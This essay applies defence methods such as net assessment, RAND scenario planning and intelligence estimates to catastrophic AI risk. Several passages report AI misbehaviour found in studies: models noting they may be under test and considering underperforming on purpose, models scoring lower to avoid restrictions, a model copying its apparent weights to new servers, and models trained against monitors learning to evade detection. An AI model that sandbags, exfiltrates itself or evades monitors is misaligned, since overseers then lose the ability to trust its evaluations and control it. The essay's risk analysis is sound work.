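# Defence technology assessment methods and catastrophic AI risk: net assessment, RAND scenarios, JASON reviews and intelligence estimates

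## The assessment problem and the four methods

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) systems, through misuse or loss of control, cause death or disruption on a national or global scale. Misuse means that people direct a system to do harm, for instance to help them make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Definitions of "catastrophic" vary. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) refers to several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

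Defence establishments have worked on a similar problem for about eighty years. They had to plan against weapons that nobody had yet built or that an opponent kept hidden, and they could not wait for a war to test their judgements. This work produced four main methods: net assessment; the RAND Corporation's scenario, gaming and expert-judgement methods; technical reviews by a group of scientists called JASON; and intelligence estimates. Each depends on certain conditions, and AI meets some of them better than others.

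### Why catastrophic AI risk is hard to assess

Insurers price fire cover using records of past fires, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over a hundred experts helped to produce, is the fullest official survey of the evidence. For risks that depend on future capabilities, it had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument.

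The technology also changes while people are assessing it. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft and pass. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not capture. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed.

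Developers hold most of the existing evidence. They know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they run more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting a model from theft. Outside scientists cannot get round the secrecy by building their own model, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

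A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, usually before or soon after its release. Even a genuine result may predict little about how the model performs in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. During evaluations of OpenAI's o3, the text the model produced while working towards its answers mentioned that the task might be a test and, in one case, the option of doing badly on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. These laboratory findings may not carry over to everyday use, but they make a test that finds no dangerous capability weaker evidence that a model is safe.

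### What defence analysts faced

Cold War analysts would have recognised these problems. Sherman Kent, who chaired the Board of National Estimates at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1952 to 1967, described his subject as a world of tight security and "skillfully planned deceptions". Kent admits in *Words of Estimative Probability* that in such a world analysts often lack the evidence to quote odds on the questions that matter most.

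Intelligence estimates can be badly wrong. In September 1962, the US intelligence agencies issued a special estimate arguing that the Soviet Union was unlikely to station offensive missiles in Cuba. According to the introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), the United States discovered the missiles only because the Director of Central Intelligence, John McCone, ignored his analysts' advice and pressed for U-2 spy plane flights.

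The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on its Soviet analysis, records that almost all collection and analysis went into estimating Soviet capabilities. Analysts mostly relied on implicit assumptions about Soviet strategy, meaning how Moscow would use its forces. People assessing AI face the same temptation to focus on capabilities, since a test score is far easier to obtain than a judgement about where people will deploy a model and what they will let it do.

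The resemblance has limits, and some of the differences make AI harder to assess while others make it easier. Soviet missiles needed factories and launch sites, which cameras could detect, whereas a trained model is a set of files that anyone holding them can copy. But an AI developer is a company subject to law, so a government can demand documents from it, which it could never do with the Soviet general staff. Deception differs too, because Soviet planners hid things on purpose, whereas a model may behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

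### Four methods and their questions

Net assessment compares two competing sides over the long term to judge which is gaining. Analysts look for lasting asymmetries between the sides and leave policy to others. The method was well suited to the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, where a small advantage lasting twenty years could matter more than a large one lasting two.

The methods developed at RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, mostly help planners work out what they would do in a given situation. A scenario is a described course of events used to test plans, and it need not be the most likely one. In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials and talk through an unfolding crisis. RAND also developed Delphi, which is generally used to obtain forecasts rather than to test plans. In Delphi, experts answer questions separately over several rounds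 and see the group's answers between rounds.

Officials sometimes need to know whether a technical claim is sound. For example, a contractor might promise a sensor that will find submarines when nobody in the ministry can check the physics. JASON, whose members are mostly academic scientists, has taken on such questions for the US government since 1960.

An intelligence estimate is a formal judgement by intelligence analysts of how likely it is that something unknown is true or that a future event will happen. Kent wrote that estimating "is what you do when you do not know". The best-known kind is the American National Intelligence Estimate. According to Ford's *Estimative Intelligence*, the agencies pool all their evidence, examine it together, and set out which trends seem likely and what might alter them. Analysts express the result in graded words such as "probably".

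### Secrets, mysteries and deep uncertainty

Kent illustrated different ways of not knowing with an officer who reports on a reconnaissance flight and makes three statements about one spot on the map. The first is that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which the camera recorded. The second is that it is almost certainly a military airfield. The officer infers this from the parked aircraft, but the people who run the airfield know. The third is that the country will probably lengthen the runways and turn the field into a strategic base. Kent remarks that the officer has now entered the "literally unknowable", because the other side may not have decided yet.

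Later writers gave the distinction its usual names, secrets and mysteries. A secret is something that someone knows and others could in principle find out, while a mystery is something nobody can yet know because it depends on future choices and events. Lord Butler, who reviewed British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction in 2004, wrote of its "inability to transform a mystery into a secret" (reproduced in Geopolitic.ro, 2024). In a 2008 RAND study, Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard prefer "puzzle" to "secret", meaning a question that has a definite answer if one can get the information, whereas no amount of information settles a mystery.

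Puzzles and mysteries call for different work. The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle, and more satellites helped to solve it. Mysteries, Treverton argues in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, can only be framed, by identifying the critical factors and thinking about how they might interact. He thinks US intelligence went wrong on Iraq partly by treating its weapons purely as a puzzle. If analysts had also asked how Saddam Hussein saw his situation, they might have considered that he feared his neighbours more than the United States and was boasting of weapons he did not have. The CIA's *Limits of Prediction*, an article for working analysts, advises them to tell policymakers plainly how little forecasting can deliver.

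AI has plenty of both secrets and mysteries. A trained model may have a dangerous ability that its own developer has not noticed. An assessor can class this as a secret because the ability already exists and better testing could reveal it. It is hardly a secret in the ordinary sense, since nobody knows about it. What a company will choose to release in two years, and to whom, is a mystery.

Some mysteries can still be quantified. Insurers, for example, agree closely on how many house fires to expect next year. Deep uncertainty is harder to handle because experts cannot agree on the model of a problem or on the probabilities to put into it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes catastrophic AI risk in these terms. Specialists dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters, and they have little precedent to draw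 on. No existing data settles the disagreement between experts who consider human extinction plausible and those who hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### The contrast with safety engineering

Engineers also estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened. A fault tree starts with the disaster, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with an initial mishap and works forwards, branching each time a safety system works or fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use the two together on a large scale. In failure-mode analysis, engineers go through a system part by part and work out how each part can fail and what would follow.

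Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if a main pump and a backup pump both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing cooling is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If either failure alone were enough, the chance would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or about 2 in 100. A large fault tree combines many such calculations.

The assessment depends on knowing the parts, their failure rates and the links between them. Engineers cannot list in advance the ways a general-purpose AI system can fail, because it works in open-ended settings and its errors can look like correct answers. It is also doubtful that failures are independent. If a developer sets two AI monitors to watch an AI agent, and each misses 1 dangerous action in 100, the pair will miss 1 in 10,000 only if their errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues warn that models built separately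 may still share vulnerabilities.

People were already debating this in 2023, when Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques from other industries for companies trying to build AI with human-level general ability. They left out techniques for assessing hardware reliability. Barrett and Baum had earlier proposed fault trees and event trees for AI. Koessler and Schuett thought these might be too simplistic on their own, since an AI catastrophe would involve economic and political events as well as broken components. They recommended scenario analysis, Delphi and other techniques, but insisted that even the whole set would not be enough without tests of the models themselves.

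Engineers are still trying to adapt their methods. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation that traces paths from a system's characteristics to harm in society and gives bands of risk instead of exact probabilities. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. The defence methods are worth considering because people devised them for cases in which nobody had a list of the system's parts.

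### What the methods need in order to work

A transfer condition is something that must be true for a method to work. If a condition held for Soviet bombers but does not hold for AI, the method's past successes are weak evidence that it will work for AI. Six such conditions matter most.

The most basic requirement for any comparison is an identifiable opponent or, failing that, a rival quantity. Two states racing to build AI give an analyst two sides to compare. Loss of control involves no enemy whose plans an analyst could study, so the analyst might instead compare two quantities, such as how fast models are gaining abilities and how fast overseers are gaining the means to check them.

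Assessors also need observable signs that tend to change before the feared event happens. A photo interpreter could infer something about an airfield's purpose from its hardened aircraft stands. Test scores and incident reports could serve as indicators for AI, though scores become less useful once models can recognise a test. Reasoning from such signs to a conclusion requires settled theory. A physicist who knows a missile's engine and fuel load can work out roughly how far it will fly. Nobody can make an equivalent calculation for an AI model, and even the developers who designed a new model cannot always predict what it will do.

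Assessors need access to the systems, data and people that hold the evidence, and enough independence to report an unwelcome answer. These needs conflict. The people with the best access to advanced AI, for example, work for the companies that sell it. Governments have faced this conflict before. Kent's board had the authority to issue unwelcome judgements, and participating agencies had a guaranteed right to dissent, but by the 1960s the board's detachment had left it with few friends in Washington. The Nixon administration was openly hostile to it, and a 1973 reorganisation abolished the Office of National Estimates, which included the board.

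Feedback on past judgements is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. Events proved the 1962 Cuban estimate wrong within weeks, but prevention usually gives no such clear feedback. As Treverton points out in Smithsonian magazine, the absence of a terrorist attack may mean that the defences worked, that the country was lucky, or that someone overstated the threat. Another year without an AI catastrophe is ambiguous in the same way. Assessors can get feedback only by also judging smaller events whose outcomes they will be able to observe.

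### A question to try the methods on

One such event serves as a common test for the four methods. The question is whether, between December 2026 and December 2028, an AI agent will keep operating for a month on computers without their owners' permission. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps with limited human oversight. The agent must keep choosing and carrying out actions throughout the month, because ordinary malicious software can already stay on a stranger's machine for longer than that. The event would count whether a criminal released the agent or it left its developer's machines without anyone's instruction.

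The evidence is mixed, and some of it is old. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested two models on the steps an agent would need to copy itself and survive. They did well at obtaining computing power and unevenly on the other steps. Models of that period could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers online. But in at least one laboratory study, a model given the chance copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make a trained model what it is) to new servers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require.

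Their evidence stops in December 2025. At that point, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of task they could manage had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Now, a year later, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Task length is only a loose guide to whether an agent could survive on a hijacked server, but evidence from 2025 cannot settle whether one could do so in 2028.

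Parts of the answer are secrets, such as how unreleased models do on these steps, which some developers may already know or could find out by testing. Other parts are mysteries, such as what access companies will give their agents in 2027 and how well computer owners will have learned to spot intruders. The question also has a weakness, because an agent that hides well enough could run for its month unnoticed, and the record would wrongly show that nothing had happened.

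## Net assessment: comparing two sides of a long competition

Net assessment is the long-range comparison of two competing sides. "Net" has the same sense here as in "net profit". Just as a company subtracts its costs from its revenue, an analyst sets what one side can do against what the other can do about it. Bracken (2006) explains the term this way to American officers in *Net Assessment*, using the war-gaming names "Blue" for one's own side and "Red" for the opponent.

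Andrew Marshall, an economist who had spent more than twenty years at RAND, developed the method and ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from October 1973 until January 2015. In the early 1970s he described a net assessment as a careful comparison of American weapons, forces and policies with those of other countries. *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his full description, which includes training, logistics and how each side's way of designing equipment affects the price. Marshall meant the result "to be diagnostic".

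The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2009), also known as Directive 5111.11, defines net assessment as comparative analysis of the factors "governing the relative military capability of nations". Bracken takes a broader view, in which the method suits any problem involving competition and the opponent could be a terrorist cell or a company doing business with the Pentagon. Whether the method is useful for AI depends a good deal on which definition one accepts.

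### How analysts make a net assessment

Officials asked for net assessments before there was an agreed method for making them. In August 1972 Marshall, then on the National Security Council staff, proposed comparing how efficiently the American and Soviet military establishments worked. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird objected, partly because no well-understood method existed. In *Program for National Net Assessment*, Kissinger (1973) then gave a committee seven weeks to define the process and suggest a methodology. Marshall had already warned him that such a committee was unlikely to produce much of value and would mainly serve as a ploy to get the agencies involved.

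The method is still loosely defined. Skypek's *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (2010) notes that there are no textbooks and that people mostly learn it by apprenticeship. But the published accounts describe much the same steps.

Analysts begin by choosing the balance, the competition they will study. It may cover a region, such as Central Europe during the Cold War, or a kind of warfare, such as nuclear war. A bad choice can undermine the whole assessment. Bracken's example is General Motors, which in the 1970s watched Ford and Chrysler closely and missed Toyota and Nissan.

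Analysts then collect long series of data on both sides. Changes too small to notice in one year can be very large over twenty. In the mid-1980s China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan, and by 2006, when Bracken was writing, it had more than 800. Incomplete data, or data on only one side, can mislead badly. RAND analysts in the 1950s overrated the Soviet bomber threat because they did not know that the Bison and Bear bombers had unreliable engines and that few could have reached the United States. A handful of intelligence officers knew this but could not discuss it. People who compare AI models from outside the companies can likewise lack important facts that insiders know but cannot share.

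The next step is to look for asymmetries in doctrine, cost and organisation. Doctrine is how a force intends to fight. In 1940 Germany defeated a larger combined French and British force because it had worked out a better way to use its tanks and aircraft. Organisation matters because large bureaucracies follow routines that may not serve the country's interests. For example, the Soviet design bureaus with the most political influence got more than their share of the defence budget. Analysts who took the resulting weapons as evidence of a careful plan misread Soviet strategy.

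Choosing measures is hard. Tanks are easy to count, but an army that cannot repair its tanks may lose to one that has fewer. In a Department of Defense (1974) memorandum, an official who agreed with the message of a naval net assessment still called its measures "rather crude" and warned that anyone moderately expert could partly discredit them. Marshall's office generally preferred simple trends to elaborate computer models. To see how a balance might change, analysts project trends forward, typically by twenty to twenty-five years, and play war games in which one team acts as the opponent. The games help correct the habit of assuming that the opponent thinks like one's own side.

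The analysts finish with a diagnosis, which may point out a problem or an opportunity that senior officials have neglected. They rarely recommend a particular strategy, because analysts who push a policy start competing for influence, and others may then suspect them of fitting the evidence to the policy.

### The Soviet defence burden

One of the office's longest-running subjects was how heavily military spending weighed on the Soviet economy. Analysts measured this defence burden as military spending divided by national output, usually gross national product (GNP). Both figures were hard to estimate because the published Soviet defence budget was of little use and planners, rather than markets, set prices. The CIA therefore counted forces and weapons and estimated what they would have cost in roubles.

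In 1976 the CIA sharply raised its estimate of the burden of military spending on the Soviet economy, because new information about prices indicated that Soviet factories used more resources to make the same weapons than the agency had assumed. Marshall thought even the new figure was too low, because the CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy and left out some of the costs of military power.

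A hypothetical example shows why these corrections matter. If analysts believe that a country spends 12 units on defence out of a national output of 100, they estimate its burden at 12 per cent. If the same forces really cost 15, the burden rises to 15 per cent. If output is also only 75, the burden is 15 ÷ 75, or 20 per cent. The country has as many tanks and missiles as before, so an analyst who looks only at the military threat would not change the estimate, but a net assessor would see that the opponent is under more strain than it appeared and may not be able to compete for as long.

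*Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions* puts the total burden at about a quarter of Soviet GNP and describes how the United States could add to it. Soviet officials answered American bombers with vast numbers of air-defence missiles along an enormous border, although American ballistic missiles could have destroyed the country even if every bomber had been shot down. Bombers had other uses, so building them was a fairly cheap way for the United States to make the Soviet Union spend money on something less useful.

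This story may be too simple. According to a note in the essay itself, Soviet planners may have had better reasons than it first appears. The American bomber fleet of the 1950s was huge, and an authoritarian government might reasonably trust missile crews on the ground more than pilots in the air. Even if American pressure did waste Soviet money, that does not show how much it contributed to the Soviet collapse. American efforts that played on Soviet fears of a surprise attack may also have made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

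Marshall sponsored a study based on interviews with former Soviet officials, which the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* summarises. The study concluded that American analysts had underestimated the influence of the Soviet defence industry. It found that the industry, rather than the high command, had played a key part in driving up the number of weapons, and that analysts who missed this exaggerated how aggressive Soviet leaders were. Marshall was not entirely persuaded. But if the interviewees were right, a high defence burden was partly a sign of a powerful industrial lobby, and analysts could not have used the ratio alone to tell whether lobbying or aggressive intent explained it.

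### The 1992 assessment of a military revolution

During the 1970s Soviet military writers began to argue that better sensors, computers and precision weapons were about to transform warfare. The United States was building most of the technology, but the Soviet writers were the ones thinking hard about its consequences. In 1991 Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer who had recently joined the office, to judge whether they were right. Krepinevich (2002) published the assessment, *The Military-Technical Revolution*, ten years after completing it. In the foreword, Marshall calls it perhaps the office's best-known work.

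Krepinevich's answer was yes, but he argued that new technology produces a revolution only when armed forces also find new ways to fight and reorganise around them. British strategists were the first to describe the ideas behind the blitzkrieg, but it was the Germans who changed their army to carry them out. Krepinevich thought that the United States in 1992 was roughly where it had been in the early 1920s, with the main changes still one or two decades away.

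Much of Krepinevich's forecast has held up. He expected networks that would find targets at long range and quickly pass their locations to precision weapons. He also expected large surface ships to become more vulnerable, and weaker states to try to deny stronger ones the use of the sea rather than control it themselves. In 2022 Ukraine, which had hardly any navy, sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles fired from land. It later used explosive sea drones to help push much of the fleet away from its coast. Krepinevich also expected civilian firms to develop many of the important technologies first, which has been true of AI.

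The ranking of competitors has proved less accurate. Krepinevich put Germany and Japan among the states that could compete fully at once, and China in a second group with India, Israel and perhaps Brazil and South Africa, though he thought China might become a full competitor within twenty years. He also expected high costs to keep most states from competing. Small drones made from commercial parts have since given poor armies and some militias a cheap version of the same ability to find and strike targets.

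Another of Krepinevich's suggestions, that the United States might put less emphasis on large armoured forces and nuclear operations, now looks doubtful. Russia has since invaded Ukraine with large armoured forces and made nuclear threats to deter others from helping. Bracken, working in the same tradition, had already complained in 2006 that Americans were forgetting about nuclear weapons while China, India and others were learning to use them.

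The timescale also makes the central claim hard to test. Marshall told a Senate committee that the revolution might take twenty to fifty years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution*. Almost no single event could disprove a forecast that loose. The more specific predictions, such as the ranking of states, are easier to check, and they were less accurate than the predictions of broad trends. This is probably a reason for caution in forecasting which country will lead in AI in twenty years.

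### Critics, secrecy and the office's closure

Michael Desch, a political scientist, argued in 2014 that admirers overstated the office's successes. He was criticising a biography of Marshall by Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who had both worked in the office, and he thought them unwilling to face Marshall's faults. Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle. By 2016 the Pentagon had declassified only one of the 25 net assessments from Marshall's career, so outsiders could not count the office's failures as well as its successes.

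The 1992 assessment does not fill the gap, because Marshall called it atypical. It used little classified information and drew on many panels, whereas the office usually relied on one person or a small group. One specialist, in a book review published by the U.S. Space Force, wanted more historical cases of how to structure an assessment but supposed that classification ruled them out.

Marshall's defenders reasonably justify the secrecy by saying that a good net assessment is as frank about Blue's weaknesses as about Red's, so publishing it would show the opponent where Blue is weak. They also say that Marshall looked further ahead than others in the Pentagon and noticed problems that nobody else was working on. According to Bracken, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that his own institute had the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. When an official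 objected, Kahn replied that two junior staff had spent a couple of days on the subject, which was more thought than the whole department had given it.

The story is a good argument for having such an office, but it does not show that the office's answers were right. A government deciding how far to trust a net assessment of AI has no record of how often past assessments were right, so I think Desch's complaint about scoring still holds, whatever one thinks of Marshall.

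The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office closed in March 2025, then restored it that October with a smaller budget and a lower standing. Other countries have been taking up the method. Australia's 2023 Defence Strategic Review recommended it, as The Forge's *Net Assessment* explains. Schaefer (2026) reviewed the research and set out requirements for a German version.

### The United States and China

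This is the AI competition that most resembles the one Marshall studied. Both sides are states with budgets, armed forces and large bureaucracies, and each reacts to what the other does.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in September 2025 that several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek performed worse than American models and were easier for an attacker to hijack. Those DeepSeek models are now old. CAISI also belongs to one of the two competitors, so a careful analyst would want the same tests run by someone with no stake in the result.

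Another measure is the open-weight gap, which is how many months or years the best models that anyone can download trail the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. In 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese and trailed by months. An analyst can calculate the gap by dividing the difference in test scores by the rate at which the best score is rising. If the best closed model is 3 points ahead and the top score rises by 12 points a year, the gap is 3 ÷ 12 years, or three months. If progress doubles to 24 points a year, the same 3 points equal about six weeks. The gap also depends on the tests, since a model may be close behind in mathematics and further behind in breaking into computers.

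The gap is an imperfect guide to the balance between the countries because developers in both may have stronger models that they have not released. But it does show an asymmetry that matters for catastrophic risk. Companies can monitor the use of a closed model and cut off customers who misuse it, but they cannot take back weights they have published. A country with a wide lead could therefore still face criminals using last year's best model.

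Knowing who is ahead also does little to show whether the race itself is dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that an all-out race is a serious risk to American security, especially if each state expects the first to build human-level general AI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against an opponent's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. A net assessor would stop short of recommending a strategy, but this one suggests a better balance to study. Analysts could compare how much damage each side could do with how much the other could absorb, and treat the lead in model quality as one input.

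### Attackers and defenders

Here Red is anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and Blue is everyone trying to keep them out. Net assessment suits this competition because the two sides constantly respond to each other.

Evidence about attackers includes tests of what AI models can do, such as the UK AI Security Institute's measurements of their cyber abilities over time. For defenders, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers have already used, and security companies publish figures on how long intruders remain in a network before anyone notices. These defensive records omit intrusions that nobody detects.

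An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all. Defenders have advantages too. A software company has its own source code and can use a model to search it for flaws before an attacker sees the product. Whether this protects users depends on organisation, the subject that Bracken thinks analysts most often neglect. A model might find a flaw in an hour and write the repair in another, but a hospital may need weeks to install the repair because it cannot switch off its machines. If AI helps both sides find flaws faster but the hospital still takes weeks to install repairs, attackers gain. An analyst should therefore measure how long repairs take to reach ordinary users, as well as how good each side's models are.

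### Capability and safeguards

The balance most relevant to loss of control compares what models can do with how well people can check and restrain them. There is less data on safeguards than on capability, where measurements show that the length of programming task agents can manage has doubled every seven months. To test safeguards, testers record how long it takes an expert to get round a model's refusals, and researchers plant harmful actions in an agent's work to see how many a monitor catches. These are mostly separate experiments on different models, and they do not yet form a long time series.

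A simple calculation illustrates how an analyst could compare AI agents with their overseers. Suppose the longest task that overseers can reliably check doubles every twelve months, while the longest task that agents can complete continues to double every seven. Over two years, the first doubles twice and the second about 3.4 times, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of about 2.7. Overseers who could check everything at the start would then be able to check tasks only about a third as long as those agents could complete. The twelve-month figure is invented, and measuring the real one would be more useful than producing another capability score.

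The calculation also shows why Marshall's usual horizon is too long for AI. A trend that doubles every seven months doubles about 34 times in twenty years. Starting from half an hour, agents in 2045 would handle tasks that take a person more than a million years. Something will interrupt the trend, or make the measure meaningless, long before then. A net assessment of AI probably has to look two or three years ahead and be redone every few months, which removes some of its advantage over quicker kinds of analysis.

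### Does the method need a rival state?

A sceptic could accept the balance between the United States and China but reject the one between capability and safeguards, because the official definition of net assessment refers to nations. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, has no defence budget, ministry or published doctrine. Marshall's best insights came from studying how a particular bureaucracy behaved over decades, but a developer may replace an AI model after less than a year of use.

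One reply is that net assessment needs only two quantities that respond to each other. Bracken's account partly supports this, because it centres on interaction between the sides and doesn't require the opponent to be a state. Capability and safeguards do interact. For example, a developer that finds a dangerous ability may add a monitor, and training a model against the monitor may teach the model to avoid detection.

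The reply works for comparing trends. It works less well for finding asymmetries, which usually come from an organisation's habits. The Soviet air-defence forces kept buying missiles for decades, so Americans had time to notice the habit and act on it. *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions* itself warns that studying how an opponent makes decisions may bring only brief benefits if the opponent adapts quickly. A weakness that researchers find in one AI model may be gone from the next, or the next may have learned to hide it.

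The developers, however, are organisations with budgets, deadlines and internal rivalries, and their habits may well outlast any one model. The essay suggests asking how teams inside AI companies make decisions, what incentives they have and which groups have influence. For loss of control, an analyst might look at who can delay a release, whether safety tests get shorter after a competitor's launch, and how often a company goes ahead after an unclear result. This is much closer to what Marshall's office knew how to do. Access is a problem because the companies hold most of the evidence and Blue would be studying itself.

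### The running question

Net assessment can identify the two quantities that matter most to whether an AI agent will operate for a month on computers without their owners' permission before December 2028. These are how fast the agent gains machines and how fast owners remove it from them. Net assessment will not produce a probability of such an event.

Suppose an agent starts on 10 hijacked machines and never gains another, while owners clear 10 per cent of the remaining machines each day. After 30 days, the expected number left is 10 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.4, so the agent is probably gone. If it starts on 100 machines, about four are still running. If it can replace its losses, it can continue indefinitely. It can also survive on the internet's worst-run machines. The model is crude, partly because a single alert could lead many owners to act together, but it shows that the outcome depends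 on more than the defenders' average speed.

Some asymmetries favour the defenders. A capable model needs expensive hardware, and the owners of such machines tend to notice when someone else is using them. If an agent uses a closed model through a stolen account, the provider can also shut the account, but this defence doesn't work against an open-weight model running on hijacked servers. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so they will probably have matched the closed models of December 2026 well before the end of 2028.

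This tilts the balance somewhat towards the agent, and more so if a criminal releases it and chooses its first machines. The balance would shift back if owners of powerful servers got much faster at spotting intruders, or if the open-weight gap widened to two years. An analyst with access to the developers would first ask how long their agents can keep running on test networks while somebody tries to remove them.

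## Scenario analysis: choosing policies without agreed probabilities

A government may have to act on AI agents before anyone has run that experiment, while its advisers still disagree about the odds. RAND analysts faced the same problem with nuclear war, and over about fifty years they developed ways to compare policies without first agreeing on probabilities.

### From stories to tests of a plan

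Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked at RAND from the late 1940s until 1961, made "scenario" a planning term, borrowing the word from film. Kahn thought officials avoided thinking about how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) describes imaginary world wars set in different years, with the weapons each side might have had. One table pairs numbers of American dead with the years the economy would need to recover, from 2 million dead and one year to 160 million dead and 100 years. Many readers found this monstrous. Kahn replied that the outcomes in the table were different, and that a government that refuses to distinguish them will not prepare for the smaller disaster.

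In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener explained that the purpose of a scenario is to show, step by step, how a situation could come about and what someone could do at each step to prevent or divert it.

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army as the Cold War ended, and set it out in 1993. The method starts from an existing plan, because planners can read an alarming scenario without changing their plan. Analysts list everything the plan takes for granted, including things nobody wrote down. They keep the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning something plausible could make them false during the plan's lifetime. For each one, they choose a signpost, an event or measurement that would show the assumption starting to fail. They then add shaping actions, which help keep the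 assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose a government plans to control dangerous AI models by testing them before release. The plan assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and that once a closed model passes, nobody will be able to download an equally capable one for at least a year. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so officials can see that the second assumption is already false without estimating any probability. A signpost for the first assumption might be how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it is being tested. Funding tests that models cannot recognise would be a shaping action, and monitoring models after release would be a hedge.

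### Robust decision making

A plan can also fail because several assumptions are slightly wrong at once, and analysts who check assumptions one at a time may miss this. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes used computers to look for such combinations. The approach is now called robust decision making.

Analysts begin by asking the people involved in a decision what they are unsure about, which policies they are considering and how they would measure success. They build a model connecting these, and run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities. Next they look for what the bad futures have in common, revise the policy to cope with those conditions and run it again. Officials then see which weaknesses remain and decide whether they can accept them.

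Lempert, Popper and Bankes tried this on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Policies that fixed the level of effort in advance did badly in many futures, while a policy that set a target and relaxed it if the cost proved too high did acceptably in far more. RAND analysts later worked with a water agency in Southern California and found that its long-term plan did badly mainly when the climate became drier, the agency could import less water, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could prepare for that combination without knowing how likely it was.

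Robust decision making needs a model that estimates the consequences of each policy. Hydrologists have good models of river basins, but nobody has an accepted model for estimating how much harm would occur under a given rule about AI testing. Assumption-based planning needs much less theory, so it is easier to apply to AI.

### Three policies in three futures

In an invented example, a government is choosing between voluntary testing of AI models, mandatory testing by outsiders, and hard limits on where companies may deploy them. AI progress may be slow, fast with safeguards that work, or fast with safeguards that fail. The table gives the loss from each policy in each future, in arbitrary units, with the regret in brackets. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for that future.

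| Policy | Slow progress | Fast, safeguards work | Fast, safeguards fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Mandatory outside testing | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 60 (30) | 30 |
| Hard deployment limits | 35 (35) | 30 (10) | 30 (0) | 35 |

If progress is fast and safeguards fail, for instance, the smallest loss a government can achieve is 30, with hard limits. Voluntary testing leads to a loss of 100, so its regret is 70. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 for choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Here that policy is mandatory testing, which has a maximum regret of 30.

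Probabilities can come in afterwards. Let *p* be the chance of fast progress with failing safeguards, and suppose that the other two futures are equally likely, so each has a chance of (1 − *p*)/2. The expected losses are then:

- voluntary testing: 20(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 20 + 80*p*
- mandatory testing: 15(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 15 + 45*p*
- hard limits: 32.5(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 32.5 − 2.5*p*

Mandatory testing always beats voluntary testing. It beats hard limits when 15 + 45*p* is less than 32.5 − 2.5*p*, or when *p* is below 17.5 ÷ 47.5 (about 37 per cent).

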